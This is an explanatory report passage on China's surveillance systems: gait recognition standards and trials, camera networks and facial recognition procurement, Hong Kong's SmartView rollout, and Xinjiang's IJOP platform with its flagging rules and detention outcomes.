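Later documents show that police took the technology seriously, but reveal little about how often officers use it. Between 2020 and 2022, Watrix led more than 20 organisations in writing China's first national standard on the security of gait data. *Research on Standardization of Security of Gait Recognition Data* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard's purpose and acknowledges that organisations already collect gait data indiscriminately and misuse it. Watrix staff, police from Shandong province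 and criminal investigators from the city of Zhongshan helped write the paper. Gait data is cheap to collect because ordinary surveillance cameras are enough.

Their article says that anyone collecting gait data should tell people the purpose, get their consent and permanently delete the data when permission expires. This seems hard to do on a street, where people may not know that a camera is recording their walk.

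The Beijing draft cites the national standard but differs from it. The criminal investigation branch of the city's police drafted it with Watrix and another technology company. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation published it for comment with the date of issue left blank, so it is evidence of what the police wanted rather than what they already had. It calls for a gait database that draws mainly on networked surveillance cameras and other video equipment. The system should keep video for at least 90 days, and the draft recommends keeping gait features permanently.

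Permanent storage would not be expensive. The draft recommends less than 3 kilobytes of features per image, so a clip of 15 images would need at most 45 kilobytes. Ten million such clips would need about 450 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The system must also be able to compare one walk with ten million records within three seconds.

The accuracy targets are more modest:

- With 100,000 people in the database, the right person should come first in at least 80% of searches and appear in the top ten in at least 85%.
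- With a million people, the targets fall to 70% and 75%.

A system that only just met these targets would gain little from having an officer check ten candidates instead of one. The draft also sets no limit on false matches.

The police have continued to work on gait recognition since then. *GA/T 2185-2024* (2024) is a police standard for capturing gait for forensic use. *Gait recognition algorithm based on 3D-CNN and integrated Transformer* (Li, Dai and Yan, 2025) presents a new method developed at a Chinese police college with funding from the Ministry of Public Security.

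But examiners' expertise still seems to matter more than software when police use gait as evidence. Feng (2024), in *Video-based Gait Assisted Investigation Inspection*, writes that examiners rely mainly on their own observation and experience, and can disagree about the same person's walk. Feng, who works at the police university and the ministry's forensic centre, proposes measuring joint positions and calculating a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the similarity if the two clips show the same person, divided by its probability if they show different people. A ratio of 100 would be much more useful to a court than one examiner's impression, but Feng presents the method as future work.

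Recent purchasing plans do not show how much police use gait recognition. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *智慧刑侦实战应用系统(2026年升级改造)*, a plan for upgrading the city's criminal investigation system, lists applications that appear to cover iris matching, DNA analysis, fraud and the screening of people. Its overview lists none for gait recognition, although Watrix had named Shanghai's police among its first customers. The plan treats video investigation as a separate speciality, so the police may keep a gait tool elsewhere.

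Airports do not seem far ahead either. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep learning-based gait recognition methods and its applications in civil aviation security* that the technology has considerable potential to help identify suspects.

Watrix's claim of 20 cases is one of the few figures for police use, and it comes from a press launch. The standards and research are good evidence that Chinese police want gait recognition, but weak evidence that officers rely on it.

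### A trial at the station gates

The most informative field test of gait recognition comes from the railways rather than the police. Some Chinese stations let passengers leave by showing their faces to a camera, but masks and scarves interfere with face recognition. Li, Yan and colleagues tested whether gait could identify the passengers the face system missed.

Researchers filmed people entering Qinghe station in Beijing and linked each person's walk to their identity record at the identity check. This gave them records of 452 people on one train. When passengers left at Badaling Great Wall station, the system compared their faces and walks with these records. It identified 357 by face and 23 by gait. Facial recognition had already identified 11 of those 23, so gait added 12 people, or 2.3% of the 519 passengers travelling to that station.

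In the trial, the software found about 5% of the people in the gallery, although some could not have appeared because they were travelling to another station. The same method had scored 79.9% on the researchers' own recordings of railway passengers. The trial conditions should have favoured the software, because the gallery was tiny, the footage came from the same journey, and few people would have changed clothes on the way.

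Crowding caused much of the problem. Passengers and staff blocked the view, so the cameras often failed to record a complete gait cycle, and the software discarded those clips. People travelling together also swapped luggage and children, so a man might enter carrying a child and leave with empty hands. Others hurried to catch the train and strolled out when they arrived.

One trial on one train cannot establish how well police systems work. GaitSet is an older network, and a newer one would probably recognise more of the passengers the cameras filmed properly. But no network can compare a walk that the camera did not capture. Police could avoid this problem by using several cameras and choosing the clearest clip, if the cameras are connected. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which examined procurement records, found that coordination between China's surveillance systems was still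 "partial at best".

### What gait adds to faces, phones and identity cards

Gait adds little to what police can learn about most people. They already have several more reliable ways to find someone who carries a phone, shows an identity card at the station and leaves her face uncovered. They can also search for her face using an identity photograph, but they must record her walk before they can search for it. The railway trial shows that recording it need not be difficult, since a camera beside any identity check could film people walking and link the recordings to their names without them having to do anything unusual.

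The technology matters more for people who are trying to avoid recognition. Suppose the worker who is organising a strike leaves her phone at home, puts on a mask and walks to a meeting under an umbrella. A search of a million gait records might well return the wrong person. But if the police already suspect someone from her workshop, and a camera films its 40 employees at the factory gate every morning, the software only has to compare her gait with those of 40 people. That is closer to the laboratory task, which the software does well, though a different coat or a crowded pavement could still make it fail.

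Like facial recognition, gait recognition works best when police have already narrowed the search. It can help them remove one of the remaining ways to escape notice, but the evidence does not show that it can reliably identify strangers across a city by itself.

Gait recognition could deter people more than its accuracy justifies. Mark Nixon, a gait recognition expert at the University of Southampton, told the Taipei Times that people did not yet realise their walk could identify them. If they believe the claim of 94% accuracy, some may stay away from protests because they think a mask no longer protects them enough.

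## China's camera network and its use of facial recognition

China has the world's largest network of surveillance cameras, but no single agency built it or controls all of it. The central government set targets, and thousands of local police forces, governments and Communist Party offices bought equipment to meet them. In 2020 even the most advanced local systems could lose track of someone who crossed a county line. Hong Kong, by contrast, has a single police force, which switched on facial recognition across a citywide network in November 2026.

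### National campaigns, local cameras

A camera can only put a name to a face that the police have on file. Around the turn of the century, the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police, began moving police records into linked databases under a programme called Golden Shield. Street cameras came in a series of campaigns, which ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* describes:

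- Safe Cities began the nationwide push for video surveillance in 2003.
- Skynet followed in 2005, with a promise of round-the-clock coverage of major streets, schools and business centres.
- Smart Cities, from 2012, added networked sensors and data on how residents move around.
- Sharp Eyes extended the cameras to the countryside from 2015, with the aim of covering all key public spaces by the end of 2020.

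The Skynet and Sharp Eyes campaigns overlapped, and officials bought much the same equipment for both. Their purposes included fighting crime and keeping track of a population that had become much more mobile. Many government documents contain the same warning, word for word, that people can now cross jurisdictions to "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally".

The newest addition to China's camera network is the "city brain", software that combines footage from a city's cameras with other data so that officials can manage traffic, public services and policing from one platform. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) gives the example of Wanxiang, a platform from the Chinese AI company Megvii. It argues that AI removes the main limit on video surveillance, which is that nobody can watch millions of screens, and that smart cities will support a more precise form of authoritarian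 rule. But much of the technical evidence comes from companies' websites and trade shows, so it is a better guide to what companies sell than to how well their products work. For example, Megvii's face recognition supposedly searches a database of 10 billion faces, more than the number of people alive.

### Who buys and who supplies

ChinaFile's 2020 study gives the best picture of the buyers. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to mid-May 2020. Government offices post these notices to invite bids or announce contract winners. About 22,000 announced awards, and more than 8,500 agencies appear as buyers. Local police made up about 65% of purchasers. The Party's political and legal commissions, which supervise the police and the courts, made up about 7%, and some Party offices ran their own surveillance systems.

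The number of procurement notices for surveillance equipment grew by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, and in 2019 authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought such equipment. The phrase "human face" appeared in one award notice in 2009 and about 470 in 2019.

Local governments pay for most of this surveillance. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* counts more than 14.3 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) in purchases that mention Sharp Eyes and about 8.6 billion yuan for facial recognition, though the two totals overlap. The central government gave Sharp Eyes projects 3.1 billion yuan between 2015 and 2017, but local officials often had to meet its targets without enough money. Shawan county in Xinjiang planned to fund a 105 million yuan system through a public-private partnership. A study for the county suggested saving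 money by putting street lights on the camera posts, which could also carry advertising screens.

The share of local budgets spent on surveillance varies widely. In 2018 Zhoukou, a city of 11 million people in Henan province, spent 270 million yuan on surveillance, almost as much as its education budget. Beijing's Fengtai district spent 127 million yuan, while its education commission spent nearly 6 billion. But Fengtai, which is richer and has only about 2 million residents, spent more on surveillance per person, roughly 64 yuan compared with about 25 in Zhoukou.

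The suppliers include Hikvision and Dahua, which make cameras, and SenseTime and Megvii, which are best known for facial recognition software. Liyanage places Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and another recognition company, Yitu, in China's "AI national team", alongside companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* explains that manufacturers, Chinese or foreign, seldom install the equipment themselves, so their names do not usually appear in the initial procurement notices, though long annexes sometimes mention them. This makes it hard for outsiders to learn which algorithm a town uses, and therefore to look up the algorithm's error rates in NIST's tests.

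### What a typical system does

Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong province, is a well-documented example. In 2019 its officials planned to add 300 facial recognition cameras to a network of more than 1,100 ordinary ones. They wanted cameras at restaurants, grocery shops, kindergartens, cinemas and a martial arts gym. They also ranked places by how easily a camera could capture a face. Security checkpoints at stations came first, because people pass through them in a line, and pavements and crossings came last. This ranking is consistent with NIST's video tests, in which facial recognition software did better at a boarding gate than on a concourse.

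A tourist climbing the local mountain would have passed ten cameras placed to photograph her face. If each had a 50% chance of recognising her, and their errors were unrelated, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. In practice the errors would be related, because a mask that defeats one camera will probably defeat the others.

ChinaFile found that several local governments wanted their cameras to check faces against police blacklists in real time and send an alarm when a face matched. Luchuan county in Guangxi asked for up to five blacklists, each with a different alarm. A Party office in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district bought a system that could hold 999 blacklists, each with its own match threshold. Separate thresholds would let officials accept more false alarms when searching for the people they most wanted to find. Some systems could use several pictures of one person to map the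 person's route.

Chinese officials call people they want to watch closely "key persons". In one city in Gansu, the category included former prisoners, drug users, people with serious mental disorders, people who petition the government, and anyone thought to threaten social stability. A factory worker who led a dispute at her previous job could fit the last two descriptions.

Cameras made specifically for facial recognition were a small part of many local plans:

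| Place | All cameras | Facial recognition cameras | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chongxin county, Gansu (2019 purchase) | nearly 400 | 5 | about 1% |
| Shawan county, Xinjiang (2017 plan) | 4,791 | 70 | 1.5% |
| Xiqiao, Guangdong (network by 2019) | 1,400 | 300 | 21% |

Officials put these more expensive cameras where they expected to get the most useful images of faces or to have the most trouble. Chongxin chose its bus station and a temple popular with tourists, and the Shawan plan assigned 50 of its 70 such cameras to mosques. These cameras' shares of the total understate what the police could do, because facial recognition software can use pictures from any camera that is sharp enough.

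Police can also use cameras they do not own. Several provinces sought platforms that would send them video directly from hotels, internet cafes, petrol stations and shops. Charles Rollet of IPVM, a website that tests surveillance equipment, told ChinaFile that American police mostly ask for private footage after a crime.

### How many cameras?

Published camera totals for China range from 20 million to more than 500 million. The lowest, from a 2017 People's Weekly article cited by Liyanage, covers only Skynet. Chik, in the South China Morning Post, gives at least 200 million, a figure credited to the website PreciseSecurity. Liyanage puts the number of security cameras in the whole country at more than 500 million.

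The number of cameras in a place is a poor measure of what the police can see. ChinaFile warns that many estimates for the world's "most surveilled" places include private cameras, which may have no connection to the police. A camera above a noodle shop's till could be counted even if no officer has ever asked for its footage. The same problem affects the claim, repeated by Fortune (2020), that China has over half the world's surveillance cameras.

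Counting government cameras in one place gives a fairer comparison. Officials in Shishan, another town in Guangdong, sought 30 cameras per square kilometre, or 30% of what they defined as full coverage. Chicago already had about 50 government cameras per square kilometre in 2018. Shishan's officials intended to reach 100 eventually, twice Chicago's density.

### Gaps between systems

ChinaFile concluded that coordination was only partial, since each locality contracted for its own system. No single database held all the country's surveillance data, and even the Ministry of Public Security and its branches kept separate systems for fugitives, residents and migrants. In a 2015 policy on video surveillance, the central government criticized poor planning and inconsistent networking, and called for all cameras in key public areas to be networked. By 2019 Beijing was working on a platform that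 would let departments share footage from about 200,000 cameras, with room for a million.

Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at ASPI, told ChinaFile that the system should not be dismissed as chaos. She said that it also has a lot of standardisation, and that a project lasting decades can be effective before it is complete.

The gaps also matter less for people who stay in one place. Chinascope summarises the account of a man in Shanghai, surnamed Zheng, whom the authorities have listed as a "key monitored individual". He says three or four cameras point at his home, belonging to the city police, the district police and the local community management. The overlap may be a sign of poor coordination, but Zheng has no more privacy than he would under a unified system. If his account is typical, a fragmented network can give local officials a great deal of power over people they already know about,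 but give leaders in Beijing much less ability to track someone around the country.

ChinaFile was also unsure how well the systems worked, because procurement notices show only what officials wanted and sometimes what they bought. Its researchers could not report from inside China, and they found few notices from Xinjiang, probably because officials had removed them or never posted them. The notices stop in May 2020. *China's expanding surveillance state* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a New York Times analysis of more than 100,000 bidding documents, found that China's collection of personal data was more extensive than previously known. That is good evidence of growing ambition, but collecting more data doesn't necessarily mean that one county can search another's footage.

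Chinese police use facial recognition to check people at stations, housing estates use it at their gates, and police in some cities have displayed the faces of jaywalkers on roadside screens. Its role in political arrests is much harder to establish than these visible uses. In February 2020 police detained Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights lawyer who had hidden for nearly two months without using a mobile phone. A camera or an informer may have recognised him when he went out to exercise or eat. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that finding definitive evidence in such cases was "like trying to find a needle in the sea", because people do not know how the authorities are watching them.

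### Cameras in the interrogation waiting room

Newer products do more than identify people. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports on a police-equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, where companies promised to reduce the need for staff amid a shortage of frontline officers. The surveillance company Tiandy showed a camera that it says can measure the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people in about ten seconds. Tiandy claims more than 90% accuracy and recommends the camera for areas where suspects wait for interrogation.

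Tiandy also said the technology could warn of medical emergencies and report officers who break the rules, for example by leaving a detainee unattended or conducting an interrogation alone. This could protect detainees, and it would also let senior officers monitor their subordinates. These are sales claims, and the surveillance researcher Albert Fox Cahn told ChinaFile that companies competing for government contracts probably exaggerate what their products can do.

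### Hong Kong switches on facial recognition

Hong Kong is part of China but has its own police force and privacy law. Its police launched a camera network called SmartView in April 2024. They activated facial recognition across it on 16 November 2026, as CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reported.

Blick's *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (2026), an AFP news agency report, says Hong Kong has installed more than 5,000 cameras, while other reports say more than 10,000. The government's funding request, Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026), explains the difference. By the end of 2025, the SmartView programme had about 5,000 cameras of its own and was connected to about 6,000 belonging to other departments and organisations.

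Hong Kong's government wants about 60,000 cameras by 2028. That is fewer than the roughly 90,000 that Singapore's police have installed, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page. But The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network* reports that the police commissioner, Joe Chow, confirmed when asked that Hong Kong wanted coverage as dense as in mainland cities, saying "the more cameras, the better."

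Hong Kong police can use the new facial recognition function to search stored footage for a face, or to set an alert for when a person appears on camera. anoni.net's *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), a digest of Hong Kong press reports, reports that the police lack the computing power to run it on every camera at once. They can instead run it around the clock on selected cameras, which may be nearly as useful when they know roughly where their target will be.

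Hong Kong police described several safeguards in a statement to Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*. They said that only a small number of trained officers would have access, that a supervisor must approve each use, and that the system would log every operation for review. They also said that officers must assess any match before acting on it. The police promise to delete footage within 31 days and facial recognition data within 180 days.

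The longer limit, for facial recognition data, could matter more because the data includes times and places. Even after deleting the video, the police could use it to work out where a person had been. As of 8 November, it was unclear from press reports whether the police would keep this data only for people they search for or for everyone who passes a camera. If they keep it for everyone, they could begin investigating a woman at the end of June and trace her movements back to January, when they had no reason to suspect her. The police have said they may keep material longer when this is in the public interest.

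The supervisor who approves a search is another police officer, and the permitted purposes are broad. The police list "safeguarding national security" first, ahead of preventing crime. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, after the huge pro-democracy protests of 2019. Police arrested more than 10,000 people over those protests, according to Biometric Update. The published safeguards would help stop an officer from searching for a former girlfriend, but they would do much less to stop a government from using the police to find protest organisers, because officers could get approval for those searches.

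Outside checks are weaker. The police say the city's privacy commissioner found no regulatory problem with connecting shopping-mall cameras to SmartView, but anoni.net found no public statement from the commissioner's office. The office's general October 2025 guidance says people do not usually expect cameras to recognise and track them, so anyone using the technology needs a strong justification. Mall owners decide whether to post a notice about the police connection. A critic named Lai told AFP, in a report carried by the Jamaica Observer (2025), that it was "questionable" whether existing law could prevent the police from abusing AI surveillance.

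Police Commissioner Chow has said that the facial recognition system can cope with disguises but has declined to publish technical details, according to 星島日報's *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026). Without the error rates or match thresholds, nobody outside the force can work out how many innocent people the system will flag.

*Skynet, Sharp Eyes, and the Public Video System*, a page on Deconstructing the CCP, an anonymous website critical of the Party, says that a 2025 national regulation governs public video surveillance on the mainland. It also says that police and local governments set the requirements for building the networks and storing footage. If so, the main users of the cameras help decide how much the cameras record.

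SmartView will save the police little labour. According to the funding request, its second and third phases will cost HK$4.07 billion through 2031–32, before running costs. The government expects to save staff time worth HK$19.7 million a year from 2028–29, when maintenance and other running costs will be about HK$85 million. The case for the spending therefore depends on what the police can do with the cameras.

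### Crime, missing people and public support

Hong Kong's police credit SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 cases and make 2,831 arrests by 31 October 2026. They had not yet activated facial recognition across the network, so nearly all of the credit belongs to ordinary video and other functions, such as number-plate reading. Chow also said that street crime fell by up to 42.5% after the cameras went up, according to RTHK's *CCTV cameras effective in stopping crime* (2025). "Up to" suggests that this was the largest fall, and crime may also have fallen on streets without cameras, or moved to those streets.

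Officials in mainland China also have to deal with ordinary crime. Raoyang county in Hebei province spent more than 191 million yuan on surveillance, apparently in part to stop a gang that was stealing oil and gas.

Finding missing people is perhaps the most appealing use. During a trial in October 2026, Hong Kong police entered a photograph of a person in their eighties who had left a care home, and found them within an hour and a half of the report. The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) describes people with dementia as a particular priority. This is only one case, but the task suits the technology because the family can supply a recent photograph, the missing person is not trying to hide, and a false alert may only send an officer on a short walk.

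The police use the same procedure to find people who do not want to be found. An official explains in RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025) that officers can enter the features of a suspect or a missing person and ask the system for an alert. The software works the same way whether the person is a confused pensioner or a strike organiser.

Public opinion appears mixed. In a 2019 online survey by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre in Beijing, cited by ChinaFile, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that facial recognition had made public transport, schools, shopping areas and the shared parts of housing estates safer. But 80% were concerned about lax data security, and 57% worried that someone could track their whereabouts.

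The survey was opt-in, so its respondents may not represent the wider population. Under censorship, people who fear punishment may also hide their objections. More respondents objected to careless data storage than to tracking, perhaps because it is safer to complain about a company than about the police. People cannot object to surveillance they do not know about, and some local governments asked for equipment that would be easier to conceal.

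Support for surveillance probably depends on whom the police are watching. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies surveillance of Uyghurs, told ChinaFile that outside Xinjiang, people who are not targets either don't notice the surveillance or feel safer because of it, while in Xinjiang it frightens much of the population. A national survey will mostly reach people who are of little interest to the police, and the petitioners and labour organisers on local watchlists are too few to change its percentages much.

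## How police platforms combine data and flag people

The best-documented police data platform is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim Turkic peoples. In one week of June 2017, it flagged more than 24,000 people, and officials sent nearly two-thirds of them to camps. Most of the rules for flagging people that researchers have been able to examine were simple, and the authorities needed a huge workforce to collect data, visit homes and make arrests. Police, prosecutors and prisons elsewhere in China now say they are adding large language models to their systems, but most of the evidence for what these systems can do comes from the agencies and companies involved.

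### One number, many records

Cameras record faces, petrol stations record number plates, and phone companies record calls. These records are far more useful to the police when combined, because officers can look up one person and see them all. In China the national identity number makes this possible, because people need an identity card for many public and private services.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 study of the IJOP, found that officials were linking a wide range of personal details to this number, including people's blood type, bank account, relatives, car colour and height to the centimetre. Some checkpoints also had machines that collected phones' identifying codes without telling their owners. If a woman scans her identity card at such a checkpoint, the police can connect the phone in her bag to her name and look for it later in places without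 cameras.

Xinjiang's government began combining records after riots in July 2009 in which hundreds of people died. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, draws on interviews with three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time. They said officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the people they considered separatists and extremists. The police had databases, but these were not connected, so officials decided to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies. They also demanded full information on suspicious people and their relatives going back three generations.

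Joined records can reveal things that no single sensor could detect. Since July 2016, drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol, while a camera reads the number plate. The IJOP could then apply a rule such as:

send an alert if the driver's identity number ≠ the registered owner's identity number

Missing records can also count as evidence. The IJOP alerted officers when a phone, identity card or vehicle went "off-grid", meaning the system had lost track of it. A strike organiser who leaves her phone at home prevents the police from using it to locate her, but under such a rule the phone's inactivity could prompt them to visit her.

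### Inside the police app

Officers used a mobile app to communicate with the IJOP. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The version they examined dated from 20 November 2017. Its source code contained the forms, menus and instructions that officers saw, so the researchers could rebuild many of its screens.

The researchers had no password and did not connect to the IJOP's servers, so they saw no real data and could learn little about how the central system chose whom to flag. The app is therefore strong evidence of what officers had to ask and record, but not of how often each rule produced an alert.

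The app asked officers to log whether people used any of 51 network tools that the authorities considered suspicious. Most were foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, but the list also included virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to reach blocked websites. Chinese law did not make it a crime for individuals to use these tools. The authorities also considered other behaviour suspicious, including "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door".

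The central system sent officers "investigative missions", which required them to check a person or vehicle and return a form. Supervisors could assign them through the app. The app also recorded an officer's location whenever he submitted information and scored officials on how well they completed their work.

### From an electricity meter to a camp

Suppose a farmer in Xinjiang buys an electric saw and uses it for a week. The IJOP compares his electricity use with what it treats as normal and sends a local officer an alert with the dates and meter readings. The officer visits and chooses an explanation from a menu that includes new household appliances, renovation, farming, tools with "no reasonable domestic use", and no explanation. The officer must then say whether the police should investigate further.

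Officers may find other problems during the visit. If the farmer's phone is registered to his brother, that is a mismatch the IJOP also checks for. Officers could search the phone too. *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’*, a ChinaFile article by the anthropologist Darren Byler, describes scanners that police contractors in Xinjiang received around mid-2017, which searched phones for up to 53,000 markers of Islamic or political activity.

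Officials weigh the officer's report together with other information about the farmer. They may leave him at home, restrict his movements or send him to a "political education" camp, where the authorities hold people without trial until they consider them loyal. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), administrative officials, including police officers, made this decision, apparently without prosecutors or courts, and the person had no right to a lawyer.

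The farmer is hypothetical, but a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin described a real case involving her mother. An official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her number. When she said eleven years, he told her she was lying and that it was seven. She panicked, hung up and used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card, which is behavior the system treats as suspicious. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

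### Rules, scores and relatives

Little of this required machine learning. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP appeared to work through simple conditional statements of the form "if a, then b". Internal bulletins from June 2017, part of a leak known as the China Cables, support this. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), from the Party body directing the crackdown, lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times on the same identity card. An earlier issue, the Command's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017), reports 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. An ordinary database search of the joined records could find both groups.

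Kang reports that the IJOP ran on a program that Landasoft, a Shanghai company, had copied from i2, an IBM product for police analysis. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. The program compiled dossiers on people and gave them tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad".

Administrators often graded people on a 100-point scale, deducting points for having a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. If each deduction were ten points, a bearded 30-year-old Uyghur man would start at 70 regardless of what he had done. Officials can choose such deductions without training a model on past cases or checking whether the scores predict violence.

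The authorities used machine learning to recognise faces and number plates, and the central IJOP system may have used more advanced methods that its app did not reveal. In 2017 CETC, the state-owned military contractor that built the IJOP, opened a laboratory in Xinjiang with the regional police. The laboratory's research topics suggest that the police hoped to predict behaviour from patterns in how people meet and move.

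Rules about relatives greatly increase the number of people a system can flag. The IJOP told officers to investigate people related to someone who had a new phone number, had left the country or could not be contacted. Suppose that one person in a hundred breaks some rule, and that everyone has ten close relatives. The chance that at least one of a person's relatives has broken it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

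if the cases are unrelated. The rule about relatives would therefore reach about ten times as many people as the original rule. The real figure would be lower where several people in one family break the rule, but it would still be far above 1%.

### One week in June 2017

The Command's *Bulletin No. 14* (2017) is the best evidence of what happened to people after an alert. It reports that the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June, and lists what officials did with them.

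| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Excluding the people officials could not yet detain, 83% went to "education and training". The bulletin has no category for people whom officers checked and cleared, so they could at most be among the 419 people it does not account for. Human checks are supposed to catch a computer's mistakes, but officers here seem to have cleared almost nobody.

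The bulletin also shows that the data contained many errors. Some people had moved away, some names did not match their identity documents, and some identity cards belonged to people who had died. The Command told officials that people who were hard to check were "risks within risks" and that they should try harder to find them, rather than concluding that the system was unreliable. An error in the records could therefore make someone look more dangerous.

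China's government says it was fighting terrorism in Xinjiang, which had suffered deadly attacks, including a 2014 bombing at a railway station in the regional capital. In a 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. But the IJOP flagged almost twice that many people in a single week, in only part of the region.

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, one of the four prefectures, lists more than 2,000 people whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, with reasons for individual cases. The IJOP flagged most of them for their relationships, their communications, or travelling or staying with someone the authorities already suspected. The list gives "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for only about 10%, and it contains no allegation that any of these people committed or plotted violence. About four-fifths of them were related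 to someone who had shared banned material or been detained.

One woman on the list, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The researchers called the number and reached her sister. Uyghurs abroad also recognised 18 close relatives on the list, which supports its authenticity. The list covers only part of one prefecture, and its one-line entries may leave out other reasons for a detention, but it is consistent with the rules in the app.

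### When the computer cannot lie

Nureli Abliz, one of the engineers Kang interviewed, said that officers were told "computers cannot lie" and that the IJOP's targets were "absolutely correct". But emails from the system's maker, Landasoft, show its engineers rushing to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom the system had wrongly classed as high-risk. A former police officer who checked people's identity cards found that cameras had often misidentified them.

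Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, was flagged in 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake, but when he found her name in the IJOP, he told her she would end up in the camps. He trusted the system more than his own knowledge of her, or at least did not dare to contradict it. Police officers also had good reason to be afraid, since one young officer who had sent many people to the camps was later flagged himself.

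An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that local quotas also drove arrests. Officers met them by arresting drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy, then accusing them of extremism, the official said. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch has called predictive policing platforms "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression, but has also said that technology was turbocharging it. Both descriptions fit the evidence, because the IJOP produced many names and officials could use them to fill quotas whether or not it had flagged the right people.

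Officers did not always obey, either. The same official said that he and his colleagues later marked few people as suspicious. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, wait for him to say yes, and record that everything was fine. They had too many alerts to investigate properly, and some officers felt guilty. Kang describes officers obeying out of fear during the mass arrests, whereas the faked checks seem to have become common only later.

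To run the system, the authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers and built more than 7,000 police outposts, often only a few hundred metres apart. From 2014 they also sent 200,000 officials to visit residents regularly, and some stayed in Muslim families' homes. There is no evidence that families could refuse. Much of the IJOP's information about households came from people who visited homes and recorded it on phones.

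### A student's VPN

Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, went home to the town of Kuytun in Xinjiang in 2017. She is Hui, a member of a Chinese-speaking Muslim minority. The police noticed that she had used a VPN to reach websites including her university email, and they could treat VPN use as a sign of religious extremism. They held her for several months without formal legal proceedings, in a cell with eleven other women from Muslim minorities.

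After her release, the authorities did not allow her to leave her neighbourhood's police district without permission. In the summer of 2019 she scanned her identity card at a shopping mall and looked into the camera, and an alarm went off. She usually claimed that she had left her card at home and acted like a confident student from the Han majority, but this time she forgot. The guards might well have believed that story, but scanning the card allowed the system to connect her face to her detention and the limits on her movements.

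Neighbourhood officials let Zhou off with a warning. She said she began staying at home all the time, and she returned to the United States that September. Her story shows that a platform can restrict people long after their release, but ChinaFile presents it as an example of a local "Safe City" system, so it does not show exactly what the IJOP did.

### Software that looks for Uyghur faces

An ethnicity classifier assigns a face to a group instead of matching it to a known person. Engineers train it on many faces labelled "Uyghur" or "not Uyghur", and it then scores how closely a new face resembles the first group.

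IPVM, a website that tests surveillance equipment, reported in December 2020 that Huawei and Megvii had worked together on a "Uighur alarm" to detect Uyghur faces on video. Megvii has denied doing business in Xinjiang beyond selling systems that register hotel guests. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance company promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition". This evidence shows that companies developed or advertised ethnic recognition, but not how many police forces used it or how well it worked.

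Police in Xinjiang have little need for software that guesses a person's ethnicity, because identity cards state it. The software would be more useful in a distant city where the police want to notice Uyghurs as they arrive, but a larger share of its alerts would be wrong there. Suppose 5,000 of a city's 10 million residents are Uyghur, and the classifier recognises 90% of them and wrongly labels 1% of everyone else. It would correctly label 4,500 people and wrongly label nearly 100,000, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would single people out for their ethnicity rather than for anything they had done.

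### Xinjiang in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have much less inside information about the IJOP today than about its first two years. In 2018 and 2019, officials were already using its data for purposes that could continue even if no one were sent to a camp, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and welfare programmes, and choosing politically reliable people to send to factories elsewhere in China.

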